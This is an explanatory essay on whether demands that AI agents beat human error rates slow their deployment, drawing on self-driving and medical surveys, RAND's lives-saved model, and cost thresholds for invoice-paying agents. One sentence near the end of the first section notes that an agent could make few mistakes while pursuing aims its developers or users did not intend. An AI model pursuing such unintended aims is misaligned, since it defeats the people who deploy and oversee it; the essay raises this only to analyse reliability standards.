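# Superhuman reliability demands as a brake on deploying autonomous AI agents

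## What a superhuman reliability demand is, and when it can slow deployment

A superhuman reliability demand requires a machine to make fewer errors than the people who now do a job before it may take over that job. Researchers have found such demands in surveys about self-driving cars and medical software. The same issue now arises for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending payments or changing files. If decision-makers hold agents to this standard, companies may hand over consequential work later than the technology would allow.

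Suppose a company could use an AI agent to match its invoices against orders and pay them. The agent gets as many invoices wrong as the clerk it would replace, say two in every hundred, and costs less. The error rate gives the company no reason to prefer the clerk, but many people would still refuse to use the agent.

The head of finance might refuse because she has complained for years that two in a hundred isn't good enough. An accountant might refuse because a clerk who pays the wrong supplier can explain himself and lose his job over it. The clerk's manager might point out that she used to check his payments before they went out, and that the new plan removes that check. Someone else might worry that copies of one agent can make the same mistake on the same day at every company that uses it, whereas a clerk's mistakes are scattered. Swedish women gave similar reasons in *Women’s perceptions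 and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. They found human mistakes understandable but expected technology not to make any, and two feared that an AI's mistakes would be systematic.

Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs at least as well as a human "algorithm aversion". In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced part of this reluctance to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In five studies, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched it beat the human forecaster.

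### Error rate, human baseline, reliability, supervision

An error rate is the share of tasks on which an agent or a person produces a wrong or harmful result. How much a given rate matters depends on the task. A 2% error rate is much less serious on recurring bills from a known supplier than on first payments to a foreign account. Tungsten Automation, an invoice-software vendor, makes a similar distinction in PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*. It says routine supplier payments can run automatically, while payments that are large or involve unusual locations can still warrant a person's review.

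The human baseline is the error rate of the people who now do the task, under the conditions in which they do it. For invoices, that rate is not zero. In its 2026 fiscal year, BILL, a payments platform for small businesses, flagged about $1.5 billion of customer payments that came from simple mistakes or unusual activity, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*. The figure is BILL's own, and it doesn't give the error rate of clerks because it includes payments that were merely unusual and mistakes made by suppliers.

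For other kinds of error, the human baseline is extremely low. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates how rarely McDonald's workers shout racial slurs at customers. The chain serves 70 million people a day. If about one such incident a year makes the news, and one in ten such incidents does, the rate is roughly one in 2.5 billion customers. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the baseline would still be far below anything an ordinary test of an AI model can measure. Commenters objected that people do not achieve such rates alone, because engineers, procedures and colleagues stop many human errors before they do harm. This objection is fair, and it is why the definition of the baseline includes the conditions of work.

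So an agent can match the clerk on wrong amounts and still fall far short of him on some rare and ruinous mistake that he practically never makes. Average success hides this. Reliability, as distinct from average success, is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bounded its failures are. The four parts come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who took them from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering:

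- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it runs the same task again.
- Robustness: performance holds up when someone rewords the instruction or a tool fails.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual results.
- Safety, which they use in a narrow sense: when the agent fails, the damage stays limited.

Their measure of outcome consistency shows why the distinction matters. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* on that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other completes each task six times out of ten, so it scores (0.2)², or 0.04. A company can work with the consistent agent by sending the 40 tasks it fails to a person, but it can't tell which of the inconsistent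 agent's tasks to send. Someone who rejects the inconsistent agent, even though its error rate is the same as the clerk's, may be responding to a real defect.

Unsupervised operation means that an agent's actions take effect without a person approving each one first. Payment software comes close to this. An agent from Coupa, which sells software to finance departments, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, by the company's own count in August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a human or a separate system must still approve the release before the money moves. Visa has since begun a pilot with BILL and the billing firm Billtrust in which agents start and complete payments without human authentication, as Smith reported in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*. The pilot saves finance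 staff from typing details into a supplier's portal, but the agent pays only invoices the buyer has already approved, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*.

### Three demands that share the name "a higher standard"

People can mean quite different things when they say that agents must meet a higher standard, and much of the disagreement about whether such standards are reasonable comes from confusing these meanings.

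The head of finance in the example wants fewer errors from whoever does the job, which is a general high bar. Studies of driving have found both this kind of bar and a stricter demand on machines. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants wanted a human driver to be safer than about 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than about 79%. They therefore asked humans for most of the margin above the median driver that they asked of the car. A general high bar can still delay machines in particular, because an agent has to meet it before being deployed, while clerks already in the job are rarely retested against it.

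A machine-only bar is a stricter standard for an agent than for a person doing the same work. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues found that Danish radiology staff would accept errors in 11.3% of knee X-ray reports from colleagues but only 6.8% from an AI. Algorithm aversion is one source of such a bar, but there can also be a sound reason for it. It is reasonable to ask more of an agent that thousands of companies share than of one clerk, because the agent's mistakes can be copied across those companies, and errors that occur together can do damage that the same number of scattered errors would not.

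The machine-only bar is well known, but it is less clear how common it is. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments with 76,142 participants, put consumers' average aversion to AI at about a fifth of a standard deviation, with effects near zero in the most recent years. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where patients often want a doctor even though the AI is more accurate. Few people want personal treatment when an invoice is paid, so on this evidence the machine-only bar should be fairly weak for much office work. However, the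 experiments mostly recorded attitudes and choices, and few participants had to state an error rate at which they would let an agent spend their employer's money.

The manager who loses her check on the work is making a different kind of demand. She raises her bar because a safeguard is going away, and she would raise it for a new clerk too if the company stopped reviewing his payments. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should scale with autonomy for this reason. While a person reviews the output, an inconsistent suggestion is an annoyance, which is how coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. Once the output is the final action, each mistake takes effect. They give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which might be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable on its own. *The acceptability to patients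 with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports a similar concern among people with this eye condition. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little to them compared with the error rate and whether anyone checked the result.

Some reliability demands look superhuman only because they are compared with a person's error rate before anyone has checked the work. Suppose a clerk gets two invoices in a hundred wrong and his manager catches half of those errors. One wrong payment in a hundred gets through, and that is the human baseline for the process. An agent that is as accurate as the clerk but works without a reviewer would double the number of wrong payments. A company that requires this agent to make no more than one error in a hundred is asking it to match the existing process, and the demand becomes superhuman only if the company requires a lower rate.

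### When a demand causes delay

A superhuman reliability demand delays deployment only while the agent's error rate lies between the human rate on the same kind of task and the lower rate demanded. In that range, the agent does at least as well as people but still isn't allowed to do the work. If it makes more errors than people, even a company that asked only for parity would reject it, and if its error rate is below the demanded rate, it passes. The Danish knee algorithm was roughly between the two rates. It made errors in 13% of cases, compared with 10 to 14% for human readers, and staff would tolerate errors in only 6.8%.

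The delay then depends on the width of the gap and how fast agents cross it. If an agent's error rate halves every *T* months, it spends *T* × log₂(*h*/*d*) months in the gap. With a baseline *h* of one wrong payment in a hundred and a demand *d* of one in a thousand, the agent needs about 3.3 halvings. That takes 20 months if its error rate halves every six months, and more than six and a half years if each halving takes two years. These speeds are only illustrations, and progress need not follow a smooth curve. Progress may be slow, since Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. By the same formula, a company that doubles the error rate it will tolerate shortens the wait by *T* months.

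The condition is hard to apply because nobody observes *a* directly. An agent may be good enough before its buyers have run enough trials to show it, and the lower the error rate they demand, the more trials they need. A run of 2,395 payments, the size of Coupa's, would contain about 24 errors at a rate of one in a hundred and two or three at one in a thousand. That is enough to tell those two rates apart, but not to tell one in a thousand from one in two thousand. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether buyers refused an agent for lack of proof or on principle.

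Complaints about unreliable agents are therefore weak evidence that superhuman reliability demands are slowing deployment. A firm that drops an agent for making too many mistakes may have found that it makes more than the firm's staff do. To attribute the decision to a superhuman standard, we need the error rates of both the agent and the staff on the same work.

### Who can impose the demand

Users can impose a superhuman reliability demand by leaving an agent switched off, or by checking everything it does, which has nearly the same effect. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports that users hold AI to higher accuracy standards at work than in private life, and suggests accountability as one possible reason but does not test it. Firms can write a threshold into their procedures, such as a minimum level of consistency an agent must reach before it moves from a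 pilot to live work. Insurers can price the risk or decline to cover losses that AI causes.

Courts usually hold companies liable for errors rather than setting an acceptable error rate, so each company works out for itself how many errors it can afford. For example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information from its chatbot, a ruling that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Regulators can set a standard directly. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made deployment depend on cars being safer than human drivers.

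Because many parties can refuse an agent, the strictest of them may decide whether it is deployed. A lenient regulator will not help an agent that no insurer will cover. Whether the demand acts as a brake on autonomous agents depends partly on whether it slows delegation, which it can do only if agents are in the gap and somebody has the power to refuse them there. It also depends on whether the demand lasts or erodes, meaning that the demanded error rate is loosened in a way that improvement in the agent does not justify.

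A demand for superhuman reliability may not be an effective safeguard. alyssavance had some hope that commercial pressure would help, since companies that need dependable products will have to work on worst-case behaviour anyway, but feared that the resulting systems would appear safe, almost always be safe, and still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Error rates also measure accidents, meaning harm from mistakes and malfunctions, and an agent may make very few mistakes while being misaligned, that is, pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend.

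## What people have demanded of machines in driving and medicine

Only 11% of Americans in a national survey said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The figure comes from Shariff and colleagues, who ran three studies with 4,566 US participants and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Half of the participants answered the same question about human drivers, and an even smaller share of them would ride with a human who was 10% safer than average, so the 11% figure does not by itself show that people hold machines to a higher standard.

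### Self-driving cars compared with human drivers

In the first study, participants imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun offering self-driving cars. They moved a slider to show how much safer than the average human driver a car would have to be for them to ride in it. Zero stood for an average accident rate, 50 for half as many accidents and 100 for no accidents. Of the 1,745 people in the analysis, 873 answered about a self-driving car and 872 about an Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had measured.

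This comparison shows that the 11% figure reflects a high bar for human drivers as well as cars. But significantly fewer people accepted a car than a human driver when either was 75% or 90% safer than average. At 50% safer, fewer also accepted the car, but that difference could have been chance.

Participants who rated their own driving more highly asked for more safety from both self-driving cars and human drivers. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This figure is more reasonable than it looks, because a typical driver is safer than average if a few dangerous drivers cause most accidents, and the slider didn't let anyone rate themselves as worse than average. Shariff and colleagues also suspected that many people had read the scale as a ranking, so in the second study they asked 896 people what share of US drivers they were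 safer than. At most half of all drivers can truthfully give an answer above 50%, but the median answer was 76%.

The second study also suggests who holds machines to a stricter standard. Its regression estimates imply that, among people who did not rank themselves above the 90th percentile, the odds of accepting a human driver at that level were more than five times the odds of accepting an equally safe car, compared with only about 1.4 times among people who did. The most confident drivers were reluctant to let anyone else drive, human or machine. A few participants were more lenient with machines. Nineteen would have ridden in a car in the bottom percentile for safety, while only one would have ridden with a human driver at that level.

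In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people ask too much of self-driving cars because they overrate themselves. They told half of the 1,925 online workers about the tendency to think oneself better than average, with driving as one of the examples. Self-ratings fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and people asked less of human drivers too. The researchers detected no change in the bar for self-driving cars, which across the whole study was 11 percentile points higher than the bar for humans. Overconfidence may therefore explain part of why people set a high bar in general, but it doesn't seem to explain what they demand of machines.

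One possible explanation is that people especially dislike being harmed by something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A car that is marketed as safe but kills its passenger resembles the second vaccine. But the driving studies did not test this explanation, and their participants stated thresholds for rides that most of them could not yet take.

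### How many lives a strict bar could cost

A strict bar does damage if the machines it keeps out would have done less harm than the people who carry on in their place. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the US policy institute RAND, estimated this damage for self-driving cars in 2017. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates their model with two scenarios:

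| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the better cars faster. The early cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and are about 90% safer by 2035. Over 15 years, their accident rate falls to a ninth of its starting level, halving roughly every five years. Without early sales, the cars don't become nearly perfect until 2040.

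The argument depends heavily on Kalra and Groves's assumption that self-driving cars improve by driving on public roads, so that holding them back also slows their progress. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that developers could learn as quickly from simulations and small test fleets, but if they could, a strict bar would cause fewer additional deaths. The other inputs RAND lists for the model include how much people will travel, how safe ordinary cars become, how fast the new cars spread and whether owners can upgrade them. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of inputs, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them and in the short run in most.

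That result is less robust than it sounds, because the combinations share one model and public backlash is not among its listed inputs. Kalra acknowledged that anger over a single crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than anything else. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Some evidence supports her worry. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and they link the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

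Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that 10% is too thin a margin when nobody can measure safety precisely. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, he suggested making cars about ten times safer than the average human driver before releasing them, which matches Kalra and Groves's 90% threshold. US drivers then caused about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions, to show that it caused fewer. A car that looks 10% safer after less driving than that may be more dangerous. Koopman's margin was meant to ensure that cars at least matched humans, although it looks like a demand for superhuman reliability.

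Koopman has since put more weight on the kind of harm. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone who dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would almost certainly reject these cars, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year. Koopman thinks parity with humans is enough on average harm, and that waiting for further improvement on that measure is no reason to hold cars back. But he adds separate conditions, such as no increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. Someone who rejects a car that is safer on average may be objecting to a concentration of risk, which a lower average accident rate would not address.

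### Acceptable errors in medicine

The Danish figures for acceptable errors in knee reports, 6.8% for an AI and 11.3% for colleagues, come from an informal phone poll of radiology staff. Lenskjold and colleagues ran it at a morning meeting in February 2022, after their department's new algorithm had got its first patient wrong. The 44 people whose answers they analysed included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Answers to each question varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The researchers excluded one participant, who would have tolerated errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3.

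The poll is therefore weak evidence for the size of the gap. Even if its averages are right, they imply a much smaller improvement than the tenfold one Koopman wanted for cars. An algorithm that matched human readers would have to, at most, roughly halve its error rate to satisfy the average respondent.

*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) asked 632 ophthalmologists, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists in Australia and New Zealand how well AI should perform compared with specialists. For disease screening, 64.1% thought it should perform better than the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for decision support, where the AI advises a specialist. Depending on the profession, 10.5% to 21.7% wanted AI to outperform even the best specialist in screening, and 19.0% to 30.9% wanted this in decision support.

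The higher bar for decision support is surprising, because there a specialist can still catch the AI's mistakes. These clinicians may have been thinking about usefulness as well as risk. An AI adviser that is no better than the specialist adds little, whereas a screening tool of average quality can still help people who would otherwise see no specialist. Respondents ranked better access to screening as the main advantage of AI, which fits this explanation, but Scheetz and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

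They also did not report a matching question about human colleagues, so the survey can't show whether the specialists held only machines to a high standard. Many might have wanted a new human colleague to be better than average too. About 81% of the specialists had never used AI in their clinical work, and response rates ranged from 5% among radiologists and radiation oncologists to 20% among ophthalmologists.

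Patients gave a rather different picture when they had to choose between whole services. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 versions of a service that decides whether an eye needs more treatment. The versions differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), in how long results took, in whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and in whether a human, an AI or nobody checked that reading. From the rankings of 181 people, they estimated how much each feature counted:

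| Feature | Share of the decision |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 34.4% |
| Whether anyone checks the first reading | 33.6% |
| Speed of the result | 21.1% |
| Human or AI as first reader | 10.9% |

Even the last figure probably overstates the preference for humans. It averages how much each person cared whether the first reader was a human or an AI, regardless of which they preferred, and the average scores for the two were almost identical. Respondents also valued an AI checker nearly as much as a human one. The average scores imply that they would have preferred a service with a 20% error rate and an AI check to one with a 5% error rate and no check. That preference may be reasonable, since people could have assumed that the check would catch many of the errors.

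The study is limited as evidence about superhuman demands because its method treats each feature as counting independently of the others, so it could not detect patients who mind an AI's mistakes much more than a human's. Participants were also self-selected, and more than half of those who started did not finish. The most frequent written comment favoured a human making the final decision with AI's help.

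### Whether stated demands predicted use

Robotaxis have since become popular where people can use them. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that paid rides with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that the company completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, its busiest month there. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, perhaps because passengers switched, though there could be other causes. Ridership grew despite people's strict answers in surveys, but this doesn't prove those answers wrong. Uber completed about 13.5 billion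 trips in 2025, roughly 500 times Waymo's yearly total at 500,000 rides a week, so a willing minority could account for all the driverless rides. Passengers may also believe that the cars already meet their standard, so ride counts alone cannot show whether people relaxed their demands with experience.

There is less evidence from diagnostic AI, and it is older. The Danish department was already using its knee algorithm to sort patients without immediate supervision, although the algorithm's error rate in testing was nearly twice what staff then said they would accept. The Swedish women in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were far less tolerant of mistakes by an AI than by a radiologist, but they said they would not opt out of screening that used AI. In both hospitals, people still read the images as well. These cases suggest that hospitals can use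 AI even when people say they hold it to a strict standard, but they are weak evidence about whether patients would accept a diagnosis that no human had reviewed.

### What carries over to AI agents

The wish for a second check probably carries over to general-purpose agents, because it concerns how a decision is made more than what kind of harm might follow. The lesson from the human-driver control group also applies, since researchers who ask only about agents will mistake a general high standard for one that applies only to machines. The size of the extra demand does not carry over, because neither 11 percentile points of driving safety nor 4.5 points on knee X-rays can be converted into a tolerable rate of wrong payments. Surveys about agents themselves are a better guide to attitudes.

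People may be more lenient about wrong payments than about errors in driving and diagnosis, partly because those errors can injure or kill people, while many wrong payments can be recovered. Some agent errors do permanent damage, though, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. The RAND argument is also stronger where people can be hurt, because it weighs lives lost by waiting against lives lost by deploying too early. If an invoice agent only matches the clerk, a company that waits for a better one gives up some savings and mostly hurts itself. The agent can still improve before it pays unsupervised, because a clerk can approve or correct each payment while the developer collects the corrections.

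Robotaxis and knee algorithms also do one fixed task. The Danish algorithm gives the same result for the same X-ray every time. A general-purpose agent may pay an invoice, rewrite a contract and delete a folder in one afternoon, and may handle the same invoice differently the next day. No single error rate describes all of that work, so a company would need a separate threshold for each kind of task, and good results on one kind would be little evidence of good results on the others.

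Authorities have usually approved a machine before passengers or patients encounter it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease autonomously. Scheetz and colleagues describe this as the first such approval in any field of medicine. Tesla still lacked the permits to run fully driverless taxis in California when Liberal.gr reported on Waymo's growth. People can rely on such approval instead of judging the machine themselves. One of the Swedish women assumed that experts must have evaluated the AI if the hospital had chosen it. A company can usually start using an invoice agent without such approval, so its managers have no licence to rely on when they judge the agent.

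People judging an agent may also have no human error rate to compare it with. Even in driving, where authorities count deaths and miles, Koopman points out that comparing new robotaxis on good roads with a population of drivers that includes drunk people in old cars is unfair. In radiology, experts disagree about the correct reading. In office work, a company may never have counted its clerks' mistakes, and its managers would then have to judge from impressions. If they overrate their staff as readily as drivers overrate themselves, an agent could match the staff's real error rate and still look worse.

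## How low an error rate unsupervised work requires

Surveys record how safe a machine has to be before people feel comfortable with it. A company that pays invoices can also calculate the error rate it needs from the cost of a mistake and the cost of catching one. Some invoices will require superhuman reliability, even if nobody at the company objects to using machines, while others can be left to an agent that is much less reliable than a human clerk.

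### Two thresholds

Suppose first that nobody reviews either the agent or the clerk. In both cases the company pays for the work and also bears the average cost of mistakes, which is the error rate multiplied by the loss per mistake. Let *a* be the agent's error rate, *h* the clerk's and *L* the loss. The agent is cheaper when its running cost plus *a* × *L* is below the clerk's cost plus *h* × *L*, which rearranges to:

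*a* < *h* + (clerk's cost − agent's cost) / *L*

The agent can therefore make more mistakes than the clerk and still be cheaper, but the more each mistake costs, the fewer extra mistakes the company can afford.

The company must also decide whether someone should check the agent's work. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors, review prevents an average loss of *s* × *a* × *L* per invoice. It is worth dropping when it costs more than that:

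*a* < review cost / (*s* × *L*)

This second threshold doesn't include the clerk's error rate, so a company that follows it isn't comparing the agent with a person, although the resulting standard may look superhuman.

A more careful clerk than the one in the earlier example might get only one invoice in a thousand wrong and cost $10 per invoice. The agent costs $0.50 per invoice. A review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors.

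| | A mistake costs $500 | A mistake costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone is cheaper than clerk alone | below 2% | below about 0.12% |
| Reviewing the agent is not worth the cost | below 1% | below 0.01% |
| Agent that can work unreviewed, compared with the clerk's 0.1% | up to ten times worse | at least ten times better |

On the cheaper invoices, an agent with a 1% error rate causes an average loss of $5 per invoice. Review costs $4 per invoice and would prevent $4 of that loss, so it breaks even. On the expensive invoices, even an agent as accurate as the clerk would cause an average loss of $50 per invoice, and the same $4 review would prevent $40 of it. Once a mistake costs more than $5,000, an agent has to be more accurate than the clerk before skipping review saves money.

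A company that refuses to let an agent work alone may still use it with a reviewer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent and reviewer cost $14.50 per expensive invoice, including average losses, compared with $60 for the clerk alone. The strict reliability requirement only delays removing the reviewer, which can save at most $4 per invoice. It would slow deployment much more in work where checking a result takes a specialist nearly as long as producing it.

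In 1986, the quality control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule, under which a factory inspects incoming parts only if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). One condition for the rule, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves. A payment might not be checked again once the money has gone, so its full loss belongs in the calculation. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI answers and calls it the standard cost-loss model.

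### How much the assumptions matter

The $10 clerk is realistic, since Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) puts the average cost of processing an invoice at $9.84. But that average includes exceptions, the 18.4% of invoices that need extra handling, so an agent that pays only the easy ones saves less than that per invoice. The most efficient fifth of companies also process invoices for 79% less than the rest. If the clerk cost $2.50 per invoice, the first threshold for $500 mistakes, which the agent must meet to be worth using alone, would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

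The clerk's error rate of 0.1% is probably too low. The median company reports that 1.5% of its payments are duplicates or errors, according to APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate*, a benchmark covering 1,686 companies. CFO.com's *Metric of the Month* gives 0.8% for top performers. If the clerk's rate were 1.5%, an agent could be cheaper at about 1.5% too, but the second threshold for $50,000 mistakes would stay at 0.01%. The 150-fold gap between those rates would overstate how much more reliability the company demands from the agent, because most of the errors in the benchmark must cost far less than $50,000. A clerk who made $50,000 mistakes on 1.5% of invoices would lose the company an average of $750 per invoice. Presumably most of the errors are small or the company gets the money back.

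The 80% catch rate is a guess, but other plausible rates would not change the result much. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates the correction of errors in US food benefits, also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, and tries 60% and 100% as well. In the invoice example, a 60% rate would move the second threshold for $50,000 mistakes to 0.013%, and a 100% rate would move it to 0.008%.

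Mistakes that reviewers introduce matter more. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends counting how often reviewers wrongly change correct output. If a reviewer spoiled one correct invoice in 10,000 and each such mistake cost $50,000, the average cost of a review would rise by about $5, and the second threshold would more than double, to about 0.02%.

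### Whether the company should review the clerk too

A good objection to the strict demand on expensive invoices is that an unreviewed clerk also causes an average loss of $50 on each one, so by the same rule the company should pay $4 to have his work checked. Whatever the numbers, if review costs the same and catches the same share of errors for both, the unreviewed agent has to be superhuman in exactly the cases where the company should review the clerk.

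Once the company reviews the clerk's invoices, only 0.02% go out wrong. An agent with an error rate of 0.01% is ten times as reliable as the clerk alone but only twice as reliable as the clerk with a reviewer.

A company that checks every payment an agent makes but not those of an equally accurate clerk needs a reason besides average accuracy. The clerk may double-check a $50,000 payment, which would make his error rate on large payments lower than his 0.1% average. The company may also simply trust people more, in which case it is holding the agent to a standard it doesn't apply to people.

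The company can also review only some of its invoices. Lonkar proposes that a system pass the documents it is unsure about to a person and accept the rest automatically. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000, so that review is worth its cost when the error rate is above 0.25%. The agent gets 1% of invoices wrong overall, so reviewing all of them is better than reviewing none. But most of its mistakes are in the tenth of invoices it is unsure about. It gets 9.1% of those wrong, compared with 0.1% of the others. Including losses from the mistakes that remain, the cost per invoice is $20 with no review, $8 with every invoice reviewed, and $5.84 with only the uncertain tenth reviewed.

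An agent may be ready to handle nine invoices in ten alone even if its average error rate still looks too high. This holds only if its confidence is a good guide to whether the whole invoice is right, and Lonkar warns that confidence scores can be accurate for individual pieces of text without being accurate for the whole invoice. Lonkar also wants separate limits for critical mistakes, because turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 can do far more damage than misspelling a word in a description.

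### Errors over many steps

An agent that pays an invoice may have to open an email, look up the supplier, find the order and compare the amounts before it sends anything. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If each step is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, the agent needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/50), or about 99.98%, per step to complete 99% of its tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete only about 60%. For the expensive invoices, where the task may fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the agent could get only about two steps in a million wrong.

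The required reliability is much easier to reach if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm needs only about 99.8% success per step to complete 99% of its tasks. Developers can therefore make an agent reliable enough for long tasks by improving how it checks its own work, even if it makes mistakes as often as before.

alyssavance used similar arithmetic in 2022 to argue that humans are very reliable. Americans drive about 100 million miles per road death. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion is fatal. There were about 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic and only a handful of fatal crashes, so if a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, the rate is around one in a billion. The best image models, by comparison, got about one handwritten digit in a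 thousand wrong. alyssavance thought this explained why self-driving cars had progressed so much more slowly than language models. Tests of AI mostly measured average performance, while driving required matching people at their worst, and each additional nine of reliability took about as much engineering effort as the last.

These figures depend heavily on how one counts decisions. ArthurB, a commenter, objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with another one. If they make only one per mile, the fatal error rate rises to one in 100 million decisions, although the roads are just as safe. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, thought it unfair to compare recognising images with avoiding catastrophe, because people often avoid catastrophe by slowing down when they don't understand what they see. An image model could likewise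 leave a digit unlabelled when its confidence is low.

The objections weaken the comparison with AI models, but they don't change the low rate of deaths per mile. That rate matters for the second threshold, which becomes extremely low when a mistake is ruinous. With the same $4 review, a mistake that costs $50 million would have to be rarer than one in ten million before the company could drop the reviewer. If clerks practically never make such a mistake, the company may only be asking the agent to match them, even though the requirement sounds superhuman.

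### How long a stricter demand delays an agent

The delay caused by a stricter reliability requirement depends on how quickly agents' error rates halve, which can be estimated from the growth of their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates these horizons mainly from software and research tasks.

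In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, because it must get through both hours without failing.

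Under this model, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. The model roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

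In the model, the chance of failing a task much shorter than the horizon is nearly proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon, so doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a given task. If horizons double every four months, requiring an error rate ten times lower adds log₂(10) × 4, or about 13 months, to the wait. Requiring one only twice as low, as in the comparison with a reviewed clerk, adds four months.

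A doubling time of four months is close to the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold, but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Ord had used the older pace of a doubling every seven months, at which each additional nine of reliability takes about two years.

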